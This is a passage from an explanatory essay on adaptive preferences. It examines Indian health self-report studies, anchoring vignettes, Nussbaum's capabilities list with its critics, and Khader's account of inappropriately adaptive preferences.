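If Sen is right that deprived people often fail to recognise their own illnesses, poor and unschooled Indians should report less illness than a doctor would find in them. Researchers have looked for this pattern in large surveys, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. One difficulty is that an ill woman may say she is well for several reasons. She may not know that she is ill, she may know how she feels but not count it as illness, or she may have got so used to her condition that it bothers her less. Most surveys don't distinguish these reasons, and an assessor can't correct for all of them in the same way.

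### Who reports more illness

The best-known challenge to Sen is *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (2009), in which Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues compared the health reports of Indians with different amounts of education, using three national surveys from 1995 to 2004. People with no education were more likely than people with the most to report each of four problems: any illness, sickness in the last 15 days, sickness in the last year, and poor general health. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, their odds of reporting sickness in the last 15 days were about 2.5 times as high. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of what people say about their health.

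Srinivasan and colleagues got a similar result from a 2014 survey of 333,104 people. Indians who had studied beyond secondary school had 41% lower odds of reporting a recent ailment than those with no schooling. But the analysis also supports Sen's comparison between states, because the odds of reporting an ailment were less than a third as high for someone in Bihar as for a similar person in Kerala. The analysis used only three age groups, so Kerala's older population may still explain some of the gap.

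These results count against the idea that unschooled people report less illness than educated people, but unschooled people may still underreport their illness. If they were three times as likely to be ill as educated people, but only half of those who were ill recognised it, they would still report more illness and the survey would miss half of their cases.

Sometimes someone else answers for the ill person. In the 2014 survey, one member of each household, usually its head, answered for everybody. People who answered for themselves had about 1.7 times the odds of having an ailment reported as people whose relatives answered for them. An assessor who reads that a farmer's wife is well should find out whether she or her husband said so.

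The pattern for wealth differs from that for schooling. *Wealth related inequalities in self reported morbidity* (2015) analyses a 2004 national survey in which people reported 89 acute and 123 chronic illnesses per 1,000 people in Kerala, compared with 26 and 19 in Bihar. Richer people reported more illness in both states. The richest fifth had about 2.5 times the poorest fifth's odds of reporting illness in Bihar, and about 1.7 times in Kerala.

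Sen could easily explain this, since money pays for the doctor's visits that reveal illness, and it probably matters most where public clinics are scarce. The paper favors another explanation for Bihar. As a society develops, chronic diseases gradually replace infections as the main cause of ill health, and they tend to affect the rich first, so rich people in Bihar may really have been less healthy. The paper gives position a larger role in Kerala, where this change was further along. In Bihar, the gap between rich and poor was indeed wider for chronic than for acute illness. But that also fits Sen's explanation, because a woman can notice a fever herself but usually needs a doctor to diagnose diabetes. Choosing between the two explanations would require medically examining people.

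Results also depend on which question people are asked. In *Self-Reported Morbidity and Self-Rated Health among the Elderly in India*, Mukhopadhyay, Cullati and colleagues (2023) found that disadvantaged older people typically reported fewer illnesses than better-off ones but were more likely to rate their general health as poor. An old woman who can't afford a doctor may not know what diseases she has but still know that she feels very ill. An assessor should therefore ask about both specific illnesses and general health.

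### Ask everyone about the same condition

One way to hold health constant is to have people judge an imaginary condition. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* reports on such an exercise with 2,311 adults in five Indian states. An interviewer described a condition, such as moderate pain with severe trouble walking, and asked each person to choose between ten years with it and a shorter time in perfect health. If a woman finds ten years with the condition exactly as good as six years in perfect health, its value to her is 6/10, or 0.6. Each person valued ten conditions.

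Rich and poor people gave almost the same values, and so did literate and illiterate people. The paper concludes that positional objectivity has no role in health reports, and that rich and poor people report different amounts of illness because their actual health differs.

This goes much too far, because the interviewer described the imaginary condition and nobody had to notice symptoms of their own. The anaemic farmer in Bihar could value a life with severe trouble doing everyday work just as a doctor would, and still blame his own tiredness on hard work. The researchers also left out 301 interviews at the request of respondents who had not understood the task, and these people may have had less schooling than the rest. The values did differ between states, and Sen's argument started from differences between states. People in Tamil Nadu valued the same condition about 0.09 lower than people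 in Uttar Pradesh, although people in Haryana valued it higher than either.

### Check reports against measurements

Better evidence comes from surveys that both question people and examine them. *Differential health reporting error among older adults in India* (Choi, Basu and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 64,866 people aged 45 and over. The survey asked whether a health professional had ever diagnosed them with high blood pressure, and then measured their blood pressure. Among people with high readings, those with no schooling were 16.6 percentage points more likely to say no than those with a middle or high school education. The gap was still 14.3 points after the researchers adjusted for income, insurance, recent medical care and other factors.

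This strongly supports Sen's claim about people who don't know that they are ill. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so someone who never sees a doctor has little chance of noticing it. She is telling the truth when she reports no diagnosis, but an assessor would be wrong to infer that her blood pressure is normal.

The results for depression are less clear. Choi and colleagues compared people's reported diagnoses with their scores on a ten-question test for symptoms. The two matched less often for unschooled people. But among people with high scores, schooling made almost no difference to whether they reported a diagnosis, probably because hardly anyone had been diagnosed.

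In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) made a similar comparison for 1,149 older people in four states and added a breathing test for lung disease. They calculate that using the self-reports to estimate how high blood pressure or lung disease affects something else, such as earnings, would understate the effect by more than 80%. They cite a figure of 68% for high blood pressure in England, so people in rich countries overlook a good deal of disease too.

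### Anchoring vignettes

An assessor has to rely on what a woman says about how much her back hurts, and people use words like "mild" and "severe" differently. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, found signs of this in a survey of 33,940 people aged 60 and over. They compared people with the same disabilities, chronic diseases and hospital stays. Among townspeople who had finished primary school, for example, those in the east, which includes Bihar, tended to rate fair or better health more favourably than those in the south, which includes Kerala. Schooling made little difference within a region. They call this "limited support" for Sen. Their comparison also depends on people knowing which chronic diseases they have.

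Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, are a more direct way to find out how people use a scale. The method has four steps.

1. People rate their own health, for example by saying whether they had no, mild, moderate, severe or extreme difficulty with moving around in the last 30 days.
2. They rate the people in the vignettes on the same scale.
3. The researcher compares the vignette ratings. Everybody has read about the same imaginary people, so if one group consistently rates them as healthier than another group does, the two groups are using the scale differently.
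4. The researcher uses these differences to adjust how people rated themselves.

*Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* (Bago d'Uva, van Doorslaer and colleagues, 2008) includes a vignette about a person who gets chest pains and becomes breathless after walking up to 200 metres. In Indonesia, 36% of people called this a severe mobility problem, almost 35% a moderate one and almost 19% a mild one, while 7% saw no problem.

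The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose women in two villages rate their own difficulty moving around from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and also rate the difficulty of Farida, who gets breathless after 200 metres. The numbers in the table are invented averages.

| Invented village | Own difficulty | Farida's difficulty | Own minus Farida's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clinic | 2.2 | 1.8 | +0.4 |
| Clinic | 2.8 | 3.4 | −0.6 |

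The women without a clinic rate their own mobility higher than the women with a clinic do. But on average they rate themselves as less mobile than Farida, while the women with a clinic rate themselves as more mobile than her. Since Farida is the same in both villages, the women without a clinic are less mobile.

An assessor shouldn't treat the last column as an exact distance, because the step from mild to moderate may be bigger than the step from moderate to severe. Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore use a statistical model instead of subtracting. In simplified form:

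h = Zβ + error

answer k if τₖ₋₁(X) ≤ h < τₖ(X)

Here h is the person's actual health, and Z and X stand for traits such as income and schooling. The coefficients β show how these traits are related to health, and each τ is a threshold between two neighbouring answers. If richer people rate their own health as worse, they may have worse health or stricter thresholds. It is hard to separate the two using self-ratings alone. But a respondent's income can't affect Farida's health, so if it affects how they rate her, it must do so by changing their thresholds.

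### What the correction changed

Bago d'Uva and colleagues applied the model to 5,129 people in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and to samples from Indonesia and three Chinese provinces. The study covered six aspects of health, including mobility, pain and sadness or worry. Richer people usually had stricter standards, as Sen would expect. In Andhra Pradesh, a person near the top of the income range was about 4% less likely than one near the bottom to say that someone in a vignette had no pain. But better-educated Indians were, if anything, more lenient than others.

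The correction strengthened the estimated link between income and good health in 14 of 18 comparisons, though usually not by much. For pain in Andhra Pradesh, the link grew by about three quarters but remained modest. The largest change in overall inequality was in China, where measured income-related inequality in pain rose by 76%.

The researchers had expected a larger correction, because rich and poor people in developing countries differ so much in death rates and malnutrition, and they suspect that the vignettes missed part of the bias. They also asked about problems people can hardly fail to notice, such as trouble walking, which may be another reason the correction was small. Much of the under-reporting in India may concern diseases that only a doctor can find. Vignettes can't correct for those, because a man with undetected high blood pressure can rate Farida exactly as a doctor would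 and still not report his own condition.

### The two assumptions

The method depends on two assumptions. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands the imaginary person's condition in the same way, apart from random error. *Response consistency* means that people rate themselves by the same standard they use for the people in the vignettes.

Vignette equivalence would fail if women in a hill village pictured Farida climbing, while women on the plain pictured her on level ground. Researchers can partially check for this by testing whether different groups rank the vignettes in the same order. Bago d'Uva and colleagues cite an analysis of the same international survey in which age, sex, education and features of the questionnaire together explained less than 0.1% of the variation in rankings. This is reassuring, but a group that read every vignette as milder than other groups did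 would still rank them in the same order.

Adaptation is a bigger threat to response consistency, but it doesn't always violate it. A woman who thinks all women's backs ache will probably also say that a woman with backache in a vignette is fine. She applies the same low standard to herself and to the woman in the vignette, so her rating of the vignette reveals that standard.

The correction fails when people have got used to their own difficulty but not to other people's. Suppose the women without a clinic rate Farida's difficulty at 3.0 instead of 1.8, because they see breathlessness after 200 metres as a real problem in a stranger. They still rate their own difficulty at 2.2, because they gave up walking any further than the well years ago and no longer miss it. Both villages now seem more mobile than Farida, and the assessor won't discover that the women without a clinic are not. *Testing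 for an Economic Gradient in Health Status Using Subjective Data* (Lokshin and Ravallion, 2012) also lists psychological adaptation to ill-health as a source of bias separate from reporting errors that vary with people's social and economic circumstances.

An assessor could check for this by asking a few dozen women from each village to walk 200 metres. If women who finish breathless have rated themselves much better off than Farida, they are probably using one standard for her and another for themselves.

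Vignettes about contentment work better when they describe feelings rather than circumstances. Suppose an assessor describes a kiln worker who earns less than the men for heavier work, and asks Jayamma how satisfied she would be in that woman's place. If Jayamma says "quite satisfied", she is mostly revealing what she thinks of the wage, and little about how she uses the word "satisfied". An assessor who adjusted her reported contentment because of this answer would be replacing her opinion with someone else's. It would be better to describe a woman who lies awake most nights worrying about money, and ask Jayamma how content that woman is.

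### When to correct a report and when to set it aside

If the thing in question is easy to measure, the assessor should measure it. Adjusting people's statements about their blood pressure is pointless when a nurse can measure it in a minute. The statements may still be useful for other purposes, such as finding out who has seen a doctor.

Correcting a report is better than discarding it when only the person can supply the information, as with pain or worry, and when people probably judge themselves and others by the same standard. An assessor who discarded every pain report from a poor district would learn nothing about pain there. Vignettes let her keep the reports and remove some of the bias.

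An assessor also has to decide which differences count as bias. In Andhra Pradesh, men were up to 7% more likely than women to say a person in a vignette had no pain. Bago d'Uva and colleagues would correct for the stricter standards of the rich, but they think women may really experience more pain from the same condition. If so, adjusting women's reports to match men's would wrongly discount women's pain.

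Some corrections also come close to assuming what they are meant to show. In a survey Mukhopadhyay uses in later work, 24.4% of the richest fifth of older Indians and 26.4% of the poorest fifth reported poor health. She suspects that biased answers from the aged poor hide a larger difference, so she uses age, education and mental ability to predict how people would rate their health, and finds that the adjusted ratings differ strongly between rich and poor. She may well be right about their health, but richer people tend to have more education, so ratings predicted partly from education would probably differ by wealth even if the original answers were accurate.

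An assessor who has neither measurements nor vignettes should set aside a district's reports of good health, but not its complaints of poor health, if ill people there probably say they are well about as often as healthy people do.

Vignette corrections are also designed for comparing groups. Even in a village where women rate Farida's trouble as mild on average, one woman may use the scale just as a doctor would. A nurse who meets her can skip the statistical model and ask how far she walks before she has to stop.

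## Check lives against a list of basic capabilities: Nussbaum

To decide whether the kiln owes Jayamma more, an assessor needs a standard of what people are entitled to, which Sen doesn't specify. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, argues that someone has to specify one, because telling governments to promote freedom isn't enough. Freedoms conflict and some are bad, so a government has to decide which ones it owes to everyone. For example, a factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air, and husbands in many societies have defended a freedom to have sex with their wives without consent.

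### Ten capabilities and a threshold

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) lists ten central capabilities, which are things people must be able to do and be to live with dignity. The last column of the table adds examples of people who might lack them.

| Capability | What a person can do | Someone who might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Live to a normal age | A woman whose district has no midwife |
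| Bodily health | Stay healthy, with enough food and decent shelter | A child who drinks from a dirty well |
| Bodily integrity | Move around freely, stay safe from assault, and make choices about sex and children | Vasanti during her marriage |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Think and imagine with the help of an adequate education, and speak and worship freely | Marta, whose parents took her out of school at twelve |
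| Emotions | Love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear stunting these feelings | A boy who grows up terrified of his father |
| Practical reason | Form a view of what is good and think critically about how to live | A novice whose teachers forbid all questions |
| Affiliation | Live with other people and care about them, and have their respect as an equal | A man whose caste keeps him out of the village temple |
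| Other species | Live in some relation to animals, plants and nature | A prisoner who never sees a tree |
| Play | Laugh, play and relax | Jayamma, if housework fills the hours after her shift |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, and own property and look for work on equal terms | A widow who can't inherit her husband's land |

Each item on Nussbaum's list needs its own argument, because she doesn't derive the list from human nature. A capacity for cruelty may be innate, but nobody thinks a child is stunted because her parents never developed it. If someone doubts that play belongs on the list, Nussbaum answers that many women come home from a job to do all the housework, which leaves them little chance of friendship, politics or good health. She adds that play is part of a worthwhile life in its own right.

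Nussbaum sets a threshold for each capability on the list, a minimum that every citizen should have. She holds that a society that leaves people below any threshold is not fully just, however rich it is. Better hospitals can't make up for a lack of religious freedom. She leaves the exact levels to each country's legislature and courts, within limits, so Germany may restrict some speech that the United States protects.

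Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, complains that the list gives no guidance when resources are scarce. Baber regards 85 years as a normal lifespan, though it is very long by historical standards, and asks whether rich countries should spend money keeping their citizens alive that long or helping poor people live longer. The complaint is fair for hard trade-offs, but it matters less to an assessor in a village with no clean water, because lacking clean water is below any sensible threshold.

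### Opportunities, not what people do with them

Nussbaum's list sets out what people should be able to do, without requiring them to do it. She gives the example of the American Amish, who believe that taking part in politics is wrong but support the right to vote. A law that forced them to vote would violate their religion, but having the right to vote does them no harm.

Nussbaum makes an exception for children, whom a government may require to attend school because their later capabilities depend on it. She makes another for respect. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, sells respectful treatment for a penny, and humiliates anyone who keeps the money. In her view, no government may offer people that choice. She would also ban slavery even if the slave had agreed to it by contract.

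Nussbaum calls a person's developed abilities, such as literacy or the confidence to speak at a meeting, her internal capabilities. If her circumstances also allow her to use them, she has a real opportunity, which Nussbaum calls a combined capability. The thresholds apply to combined capabilities. Some governments educate people well enough to discuss politics but punish them for doing it, while others let everybody speak but leave the poor without the schooling to do so effectively. An assessor who meets a woman who never votes should find out whether anyone would stop her and whether she has had the chance to learn what a vote can do.

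### How the list works as a filter

When a society chooses its basic principles, Nussbaum would ignore a habituated preference to go without something on the list but count an equally habituated preference to have it. Suppose a woman doesn't want the vote because she grew up in a village where women never voted. Her cousin wants it because she grew up in a town where everybody voted, and neither has thought about why. Nussbaum would count only the cousin's preference in deciding whether women should have the vote.

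This would be arbitrary if habit were the problem, since both women have it, but for Nussbaum neither woman's claim to the vote ever depended on wanting it. She compares voting with riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot for the right to do that, while many citizens would pay little to keep their vote, but she counts only the vote as a basic entitlement.

The filter gives a preference less weight in policy, but the person may still act on it. Jayamma's acceptance of her wage does not reduce her claim to equal pay, and nobody may force a promotion on her. This also doesn't imply that she is wrong when she says she rarely gets upset. Because the filter depends on what she is willing to go without, the assessor doesn't have to reconstruct her childhood, which Christman's test would require.

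The drawback is that the filter's results depend entirely on the list. It rightly doesn't flag the would-be opera singer, but it also wouldn't flag a man who is above every threshold and has talked himself into liking a job that bores him.

### Between welfarism and platonism

Nussbaum places her view between two extremes. Subjective welfarism treats all existing preferences as equally good grounds for policy and combines them. Platonism, a view she doubts Plato himself held, says that what people want has basically no bearing on what is good. A platonist official could decide by argument alone that villagers need a well, without ever asking them. Nussbaum thinks welfarists are right to respect people's choices but cannot criticise unjust institutions that people have come to accept. She thinks platonists care too little about what people have learned from their own lives.

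Nussbaum defends the list mainly by moral argument. She compares it with firm moral judgments and with rival theories, and revises it where the fit is poor. She gives a supporting role to informed desire, which is what people want when they know about the alternatives and are free from intimidation and desperate need.

Informed desire can expose mistakes in the list. Early versions included little about property, partly because Nussbaum taught in an American law school, where she mostly heard about property rights from people who opposed redistribution. Women in India then told her how much owning land in their own names mattered to them, and she gave property a much more prominent place.

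She also thinks that political principles are unlikely to last if informed people don't want them, and that respecting people includes giving some weight to what they want. If the great majority of people had never wanted these capabilities, one might still argue that the capabilities were good for them, but she would lose an important political reason for the list.

Men's desires give Nussbaum less support. She concedes that she has mostly described what women want for themselves, not what men are willing to grant them. She retells "Haimanti", a story by the Indian writer Rabindranath Tagore, in which a young man loves his educated wife and sees that his family's cruelty is destroying her health. He could leave with her, but his father yells at him, he does nothing, and she dies. He already knew she was suffering, so a procedure that only informed men about their wives' suffering might not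 change how some of them behave.

### Women who would not go back

The strongest evidence from people's desires comes from women who gained a capability. Nussbaum reports that women who learn to read come to value it and would not want to go back, and she says the same of women who gain sanitation, political liberty or the ability to stand up to domestic violence. In Elster's terms, this change in what they want looks like learning.

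Some women do go back to traditional lives. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil and in some respects wished to return to it. But when a political lobby asked her to help make veiling compulsory, she vehemently opposed it. Nussbaum argues that only a preference for giving up the choice itself, for oneself and everyone else, would count against the list, and that such preferences are rare.

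Iran is a harder case, because some women there apparently campaigned for general restrictions. Nussbaum replies that these women probably didn't foresee how repressive the regime would be, and that the regime has been unstable because it thwarts central capabilities. The second reply was weak even when she published it in 2000, since the regime had already lasted two decades.

Her evidence has other limits. She met many of these women through self-help groups, so she was much less likely to meet women who had tried such a group, disliked it and left. People are also reluctant to give up many things that nobody owes them. Someone who has owned a car for ten years may hate the idea of going back to the bus, but that doesn't give her a right to a car. A woman's refusal to go back to living without something is good evidence that her earlier contentment was a poor guide to whether she would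 value it once she had tried it, but weaker evidence that she was entitled to it all along.

The evidence can also count against an item. Scandinavian participants in Nussbaum's project insisted on adding a relationship with nature, but some South Asian participants considered it a romantic luxury when people were suffering. Nussbaum observes that people who are used to living with nature can get used to living without it, and vice versa. She keeps the item but has less confidence in it.

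### Do procedural tests turn into substantive ones?

Although informed desire is useful, Nussbaum would object to replacing the list with a good procedure for identifying informed desires, for the same reason she objected to Brandt's procedure.

Nussbaum also uses the example of the economist John Harsanyi, who wanted policy to follow people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that state of mind is. Vasanti, who feared her husband and destitution, was presumably not in it. But an assessor who requires freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth is adding values that Harsanyi had not openly defended. Harsanyi also excluded preferences based on malice, envy or sadism, however carefully the person had reasoned.

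Members of SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India, watch videos in which poor women like themselves do new kinds of work, and they gain the confidence to try it. Most people would say that the videos correct a mistaken view these women had of themselves, but few would say so if the videos had taught them to hide in the house all day. Nussbaum doubts that any purely formal difference separates the two kinds of video. We prefer the first kind because we already think that self-respect and economic independence are good.

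Nussbaum argues similarly about the philosopher Jean Hampton's procedural test for whether one person is exploiting another's love and care. The test relies on the equal worth of both people and on their "legitimate interests". Nussbaum thinks nobody can apply it without deciding whether a wife's legitimate interests include looking for a job, and that decision requires something like the list. But she also says she couldn't have found the right list without hearing from women under the sort of conditions Hampton describes.

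Freyenhagen, in *Autonomy's Substance*, goes further and calls the usual contrast between procedural and substantive accounts confused, because people who call an account of autonomy "content-neutral" may mean any of three things:

- It doesn't rule out any decision. John Stuart Mill's account fails this standard, because he held that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery.
- It doesn't rule out any reason for a decision. An account would fail if it allowed that people can autonomously choose suicide, but not in order to escape physical pain.
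- It contains no norms at all, even about how people should think.

Freyenhagen argues that no account can meet the last standard. Dworkin's procedural independence excludes manipulation, but calling something manipulation already involves a norm. Even a demand for consistency is open to dispute. When Saul the persecutor became Paul the apostle, his new decisions contradicted his old outlook, but this doesn't show they were any less his own.

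This refutes anyone who claims to have a value-free test, but it doesn't show that procedural tests collapse. Dworkin accepted that an autonomous person could be "a tyrant or a slave", so his account meets the first standard even though it contains norms. The distinction is hardest to maintain in cases like SEWA's, where someone has to decide whether an influence improved a person's judgement or damaged it.

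Freyenhagen would ask whether reasonable people, willing to listen to argument, could accept the norms in the account, rather than search for a neutral one. He is writing about who should have the full set of legal rights in a liberal society, but an assessor could ask the same about her own test. Agreement would not guarantee that the norms are right, since, as he points out, people once agreed on views about slavery and women that now seem indefensible.

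### Who decides which desires are informed

Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning About Well-Being*, asks whether Nussbaum covertly relies on assumptions about her own moral authority. For example, when Nussbaum appeals to informed desire, she can count a group of women's endorsement of the list in its favour but attribute their rejection of it to habit or intimidation. Unless someone else can check that judgement, no group's answer could count against the list.

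Nussbaum changed the items on property and nature in response to other people's answers, but she still decided which answers should affect the list. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* accepts that both her moral argument and her appeal to informed desire fall short as justifications for a global ethic. It proposes to defend the capabilities through discourse ethics, which justifies norms by what the people affected could agree on in a fair discussion. This gives participants more authority, although somebody still has to decide what makes a discussion fair.

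An assessor should decide what counts as informed before she hears the answers, just as she should settle the description of a position beforehand in Sen's test. She might require that a woman can read, has met people who live differently, and can talk without her husband in the room. If women who meet these conditions still reject an item on the list, the assessor has to report their rejection as evidence against the item.

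### Baber: rational women with few options

Baber thinks Nussbaum has misdescribed the women. On Baber's account, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information, so a woman can prefer something she doesn't yearn for. Jayamma would prefer a better job to her present one, but she would rather do her present job without frustration than with it. Since the better job isn't available, she is sensible to stay calm. Vasanti preferred a home without beatings, but she thought her only alternative to staying was the street. She was wrong, because her family took her back. The women of Mahabubnagar never liked dirty water, but they didn't know what could be done about it.

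Baber contrasts the poor women Nussbaum describes with the hostages in a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm. Several hostages became attached to their captors, and one begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with them. Their preferences had changed. Baber argues that Nussbaum describes no such change, and that calling poor women's preferences deformed is patronising and insulting. On Baber's view, these women need money and public services rather than lessons in self-esteem.

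This is a strong objection to the word "deformed", and it gives the assessor something to check. If the kiln offered Jayamma equal pay and promotion and she took them at once, Baber's description would fit her better. But the objection doesn't make contentment good evidence of preference. If a woman can be calm about a life she would readily leave, an assessor can infer little from her calm about whether she prefers it.

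Baber also relies on a broad idea of information. In Nigeria, the share of women who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many women in such surveys are reporting the local rules, and answer differently once they learn that other people live by other rules. That may well be right, but if knowing about other moral codes counts as relevant information, Baber's informed preferences are close to Nussbaum's informed desires, and Jaggar's question applies to both.

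The two views differ most when a preference really has changed. If a hostage would still choose her captors after learning everything relevant, Baber's theory seems to imply that she is better off with them. Nussbaum can still say that the hostage lacks bodily integrity and control over her life.

### Whose ideal is it?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* describes a common charge that universal moral theories with real content covertly build in premises not everybody shares, and so risk cultural imperialism. Nussbaum answers that the items on her list are abstract enough for each country to interpret in its own way, that people of any religion can accept them for political purposes only, and that the list includes freedom of speech and conscience. She also separates justifying the list from enforcing it. If a country doesn't recognise an item, that is a reason to try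 to persuade it, but she reserves sanctions and military force for very grave crimes.

Nussbaum cites Jawaharlal Nehru, who led India to independence, to answer the charge that it is colonialist to find adapted preferences in other people. Nehru compared British India to a country house in which the Indians were the servants, and was surprised that most of them had accepted this as natural. Recognising the adaptation was part of his case against colonial rule. The example shows that the diagnosis can help the people it describes. But Nehru was describing a group he belonged to, and a visiting assessor can't claim the same standing.

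Terlazzo's objection is about respect within a country. Suppose a woman who grew up without schooling rejects education for women, later gets an education, thinks about the question for years, and still rejects it. Terlazzo reads Nussbaum as implying that the woman's preference stays adapted until she changes her mind, because being fully capable of something includes being able to see its value. A woman from a privileged family could hold the same view without anyone calling it adapted. The woman who was deprived of schooling would also lose her standing as a judge of her own good.

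Terlazzo would instead use a list like Nussbaum's to identify conditions that make it hard for people to work out what they want. A preference would then count as adapted if the person would be very unlikely to keep it after careful reflection in better circumstances. This is a better way to judge individuals, but a government can still use Nussbaum's filter to decide what to provide. For example, it can build a girls' school in the educated dissenter's village without judging her reasoning.

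### Comfortable lives that fall short

Even a rich and peaceful society could fail on some of the items. Nussbaum notes that people whose government violates their religious freedom have a claim against it even if they are comfortable, well fed and secure in every other way. The citizens of *Brave New World* are healthy, safe and cheerful, but they have no real say in how they are governed, the authorities keep old books from them, and their conditioning leaves them little ability to form their own view of a good life. They fall short on political control, thought and practical reason, and by Nussbaum's filter their contentment doesn't reduce their claim to any of these.

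Such shortfalls are harder to detect than hunger. Nussbaum quotes the Greek philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who observed that no argument can convince a hungry person that she isn't hungry. Nussbaum thinks the desire to use one's reason is also a fairly permanent part of human nature. Perhaps it is, but someone who has never read a critical newspaper feels no pain from not having one. An assessor should therefore expect fewer complaints about a lack of political control than about a lack of food, even where the loss is as serious.

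It is also hard to tell whether people lack a capability or just aren't using it. Nussbaum infers from the high turnout in Gujarat, Vasanti's home state, that people there are able to vote, but low turnout wouldn't show that they were unable to. If nobody in a wealthy country criticises the government, they may be satisfied, frightened, or unable to imagine an alternative. An assessor could check what happened to the last few people who did criticise it, and whether an election has ever removed a government. If the law leaves people free but they still can't say why anyone might want to live differently, they probably lack the internal part of the capability. The assessor could then talk to citizens who have spent years abroad for an unrelated reason, such as a spouse's job, and ask whether they gained anything there that they would refuse to give up.

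## Examine preferences with the people who hold them: Khader and relational accounts

Serene Khader, who described the woman going hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, agrees with Nussbaum that an assessor needs some standard of what is good for people. But she wants the assessor to apply it together with the woman. A development worker who suspects that the woman's preference is adapted should work out with her whether anything is wrong and what to do about it.

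### Khader's case against autonomy tests

A public institution that wants to question adapted preferences and respect others could use a procedural test, which wouldn't commit it to a view of how people should live. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, Khader (2009) grants this advantage but uses examples from development projects to argue that procedural tests pick out the wrong preferences and give institutions bad guidance.

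An endorsement test can pick out the wrong preferences. The hungry woman feels no conflict about going without food, so she passes if she approves of this on reflection. A man who is ashamed of how much he loves soap operas fails, although his preference is not a concern for aid agencies. An agency that blamed the woman's hunger on poor reflection might also offer her the wrong help, such as a workshop on critical thinking, when she needs more food and a say in how the family divides it.

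Khader also rejects substantive theories of autonomy, according to a review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She thinks they would lead agencies to encourage people to abandon their existing values altogether. The reviewer objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about what it would be useful or decent to do. It could be wrong to tell the hungry woman to give up her beliefs about wives even if those beliefs make her less autonomous. This is a good objection to a theory of autonomy, but it matters less to an assessor, who is choosing a test for people to act on and should care what they will do with the result.

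Khader's argument also relies on intuitions about which preferences are adapted, and other people may not share philosophers' intuitions. Chakrabarty, Feiertag, McCallion and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Preferences*, surveyed lay people about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought she had adapted to the abuse, but they tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and true to her identity. Changing the story's cultural setting made no difference, but respondents' gender and political orientation did affect their attitudes. Respondents also showed some tendency to blame the woman.

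These answers fit Khader's view that someone can have an adapted preference without any defect in how she thinks. They support it only weakly, because people were judging one imaginary woman, and some may have been reluctant to call her irrational. The blame is also a warning that people who think a woman freely chose to stay may find it easier to hold her responsible for what happens to her.

### Three conditions

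Khader calls the preferences that she is worried about "inappropriately adaptive", which leaves room for sensible adaptation. In the 2011 book, a preference belongs in this category if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the minimum level of a good human life.
2. The person formed it under conditions that were not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. We believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and lived in better conditions.

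The first condition makes this a substantive test. The hungry woman meets it because she is not getting enough to eat. A would-be opera singer who has settled for teaching music does not, because music teachers can live good lives. Unlike Elster, Khader does not require that the person once wanted something better and talked herself out of it, and she allows the adaptation to be conscious and even rational. Jayamma's acceptance of her wage could therefore qualify if the wage kept her below the minimum, even though she never expected equal pay.

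The second condition excludes people who harm themselves in comfortable circumstances, such as a film star who starves himself for a role. Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims. But without a causal link, the condition is easy to meet by coincidence. A poor man who smokes heavily may meet it even if he would smoke just as much if he were rich. Weimer (2017), in *Political efficacy, respect for agency, and adaptive preferences*, quotes a later version in which Khader requires a causal relation to oppression. A preference has this relation if, for example, it would disappear if the person had better conditions or knew more of the facts.

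The third condition needs the most care because almost anyone might be persuaded of almost anything, so an overconfident official will assume that everyone meets it. The assessor should look for evidence, such as similar people who changed what they wanted when their conditions improved. For example, the change in what the women of Mahabubnagar wanted would have been good evidence about people in a neighbouring village with dirty water.

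Sometimes a preference persists after conditions improve. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* examines women who still prefer to be subordinate to men after receiving small loans that were supposed to empower them. It argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber can explain this, and instead uses recognition theory, which emphasises people's need for others' acknowledgement. If a woman's neighbours respect her for obeying her husband, a loan gives her money but no other way to earn their respect.

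An assessor could conclude that such a preference isn't adapted, since it has survived better conditions, or that the loan didn't improve the conditions that mattered. The second conclusion will often be right. Khader criticises projects that count a higher income as empowerment when it leaves women open to exploitation by their husbands, or to more violence at home. But an assessor who always reached the second conclusion could never discover that she was wrong. Before the loans arrive, she should say which improvements would count, such as a savings account that the husband can't touch and a women's group whose members respect each other for running a business.

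### Why the standard is vague

Khader is a perfectionist, meaning she thinks some things are good for people whether or not they want them. But she starts from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing, rather than a fixed list like Nussbaum's, and leaves people to fill in the details together. According to Terlazzo, Khader considers Nussbaum's way of developing the list elitist.

A vague standard is easier to agree on, because people with very different ideas of an excellent life can still agree that everyone needs enough food and some protection from violence. Khader also wants the standard to need as little justification as possible, so that a religious villager and a secular doctor can accept it without first agreeing on a philosophy. A vague standard also leaves real decisions to the people it applies to. A basic education might mean being able to read a medicine label and a contract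 in one place, and having a school certificate in another where every employer asks for one.

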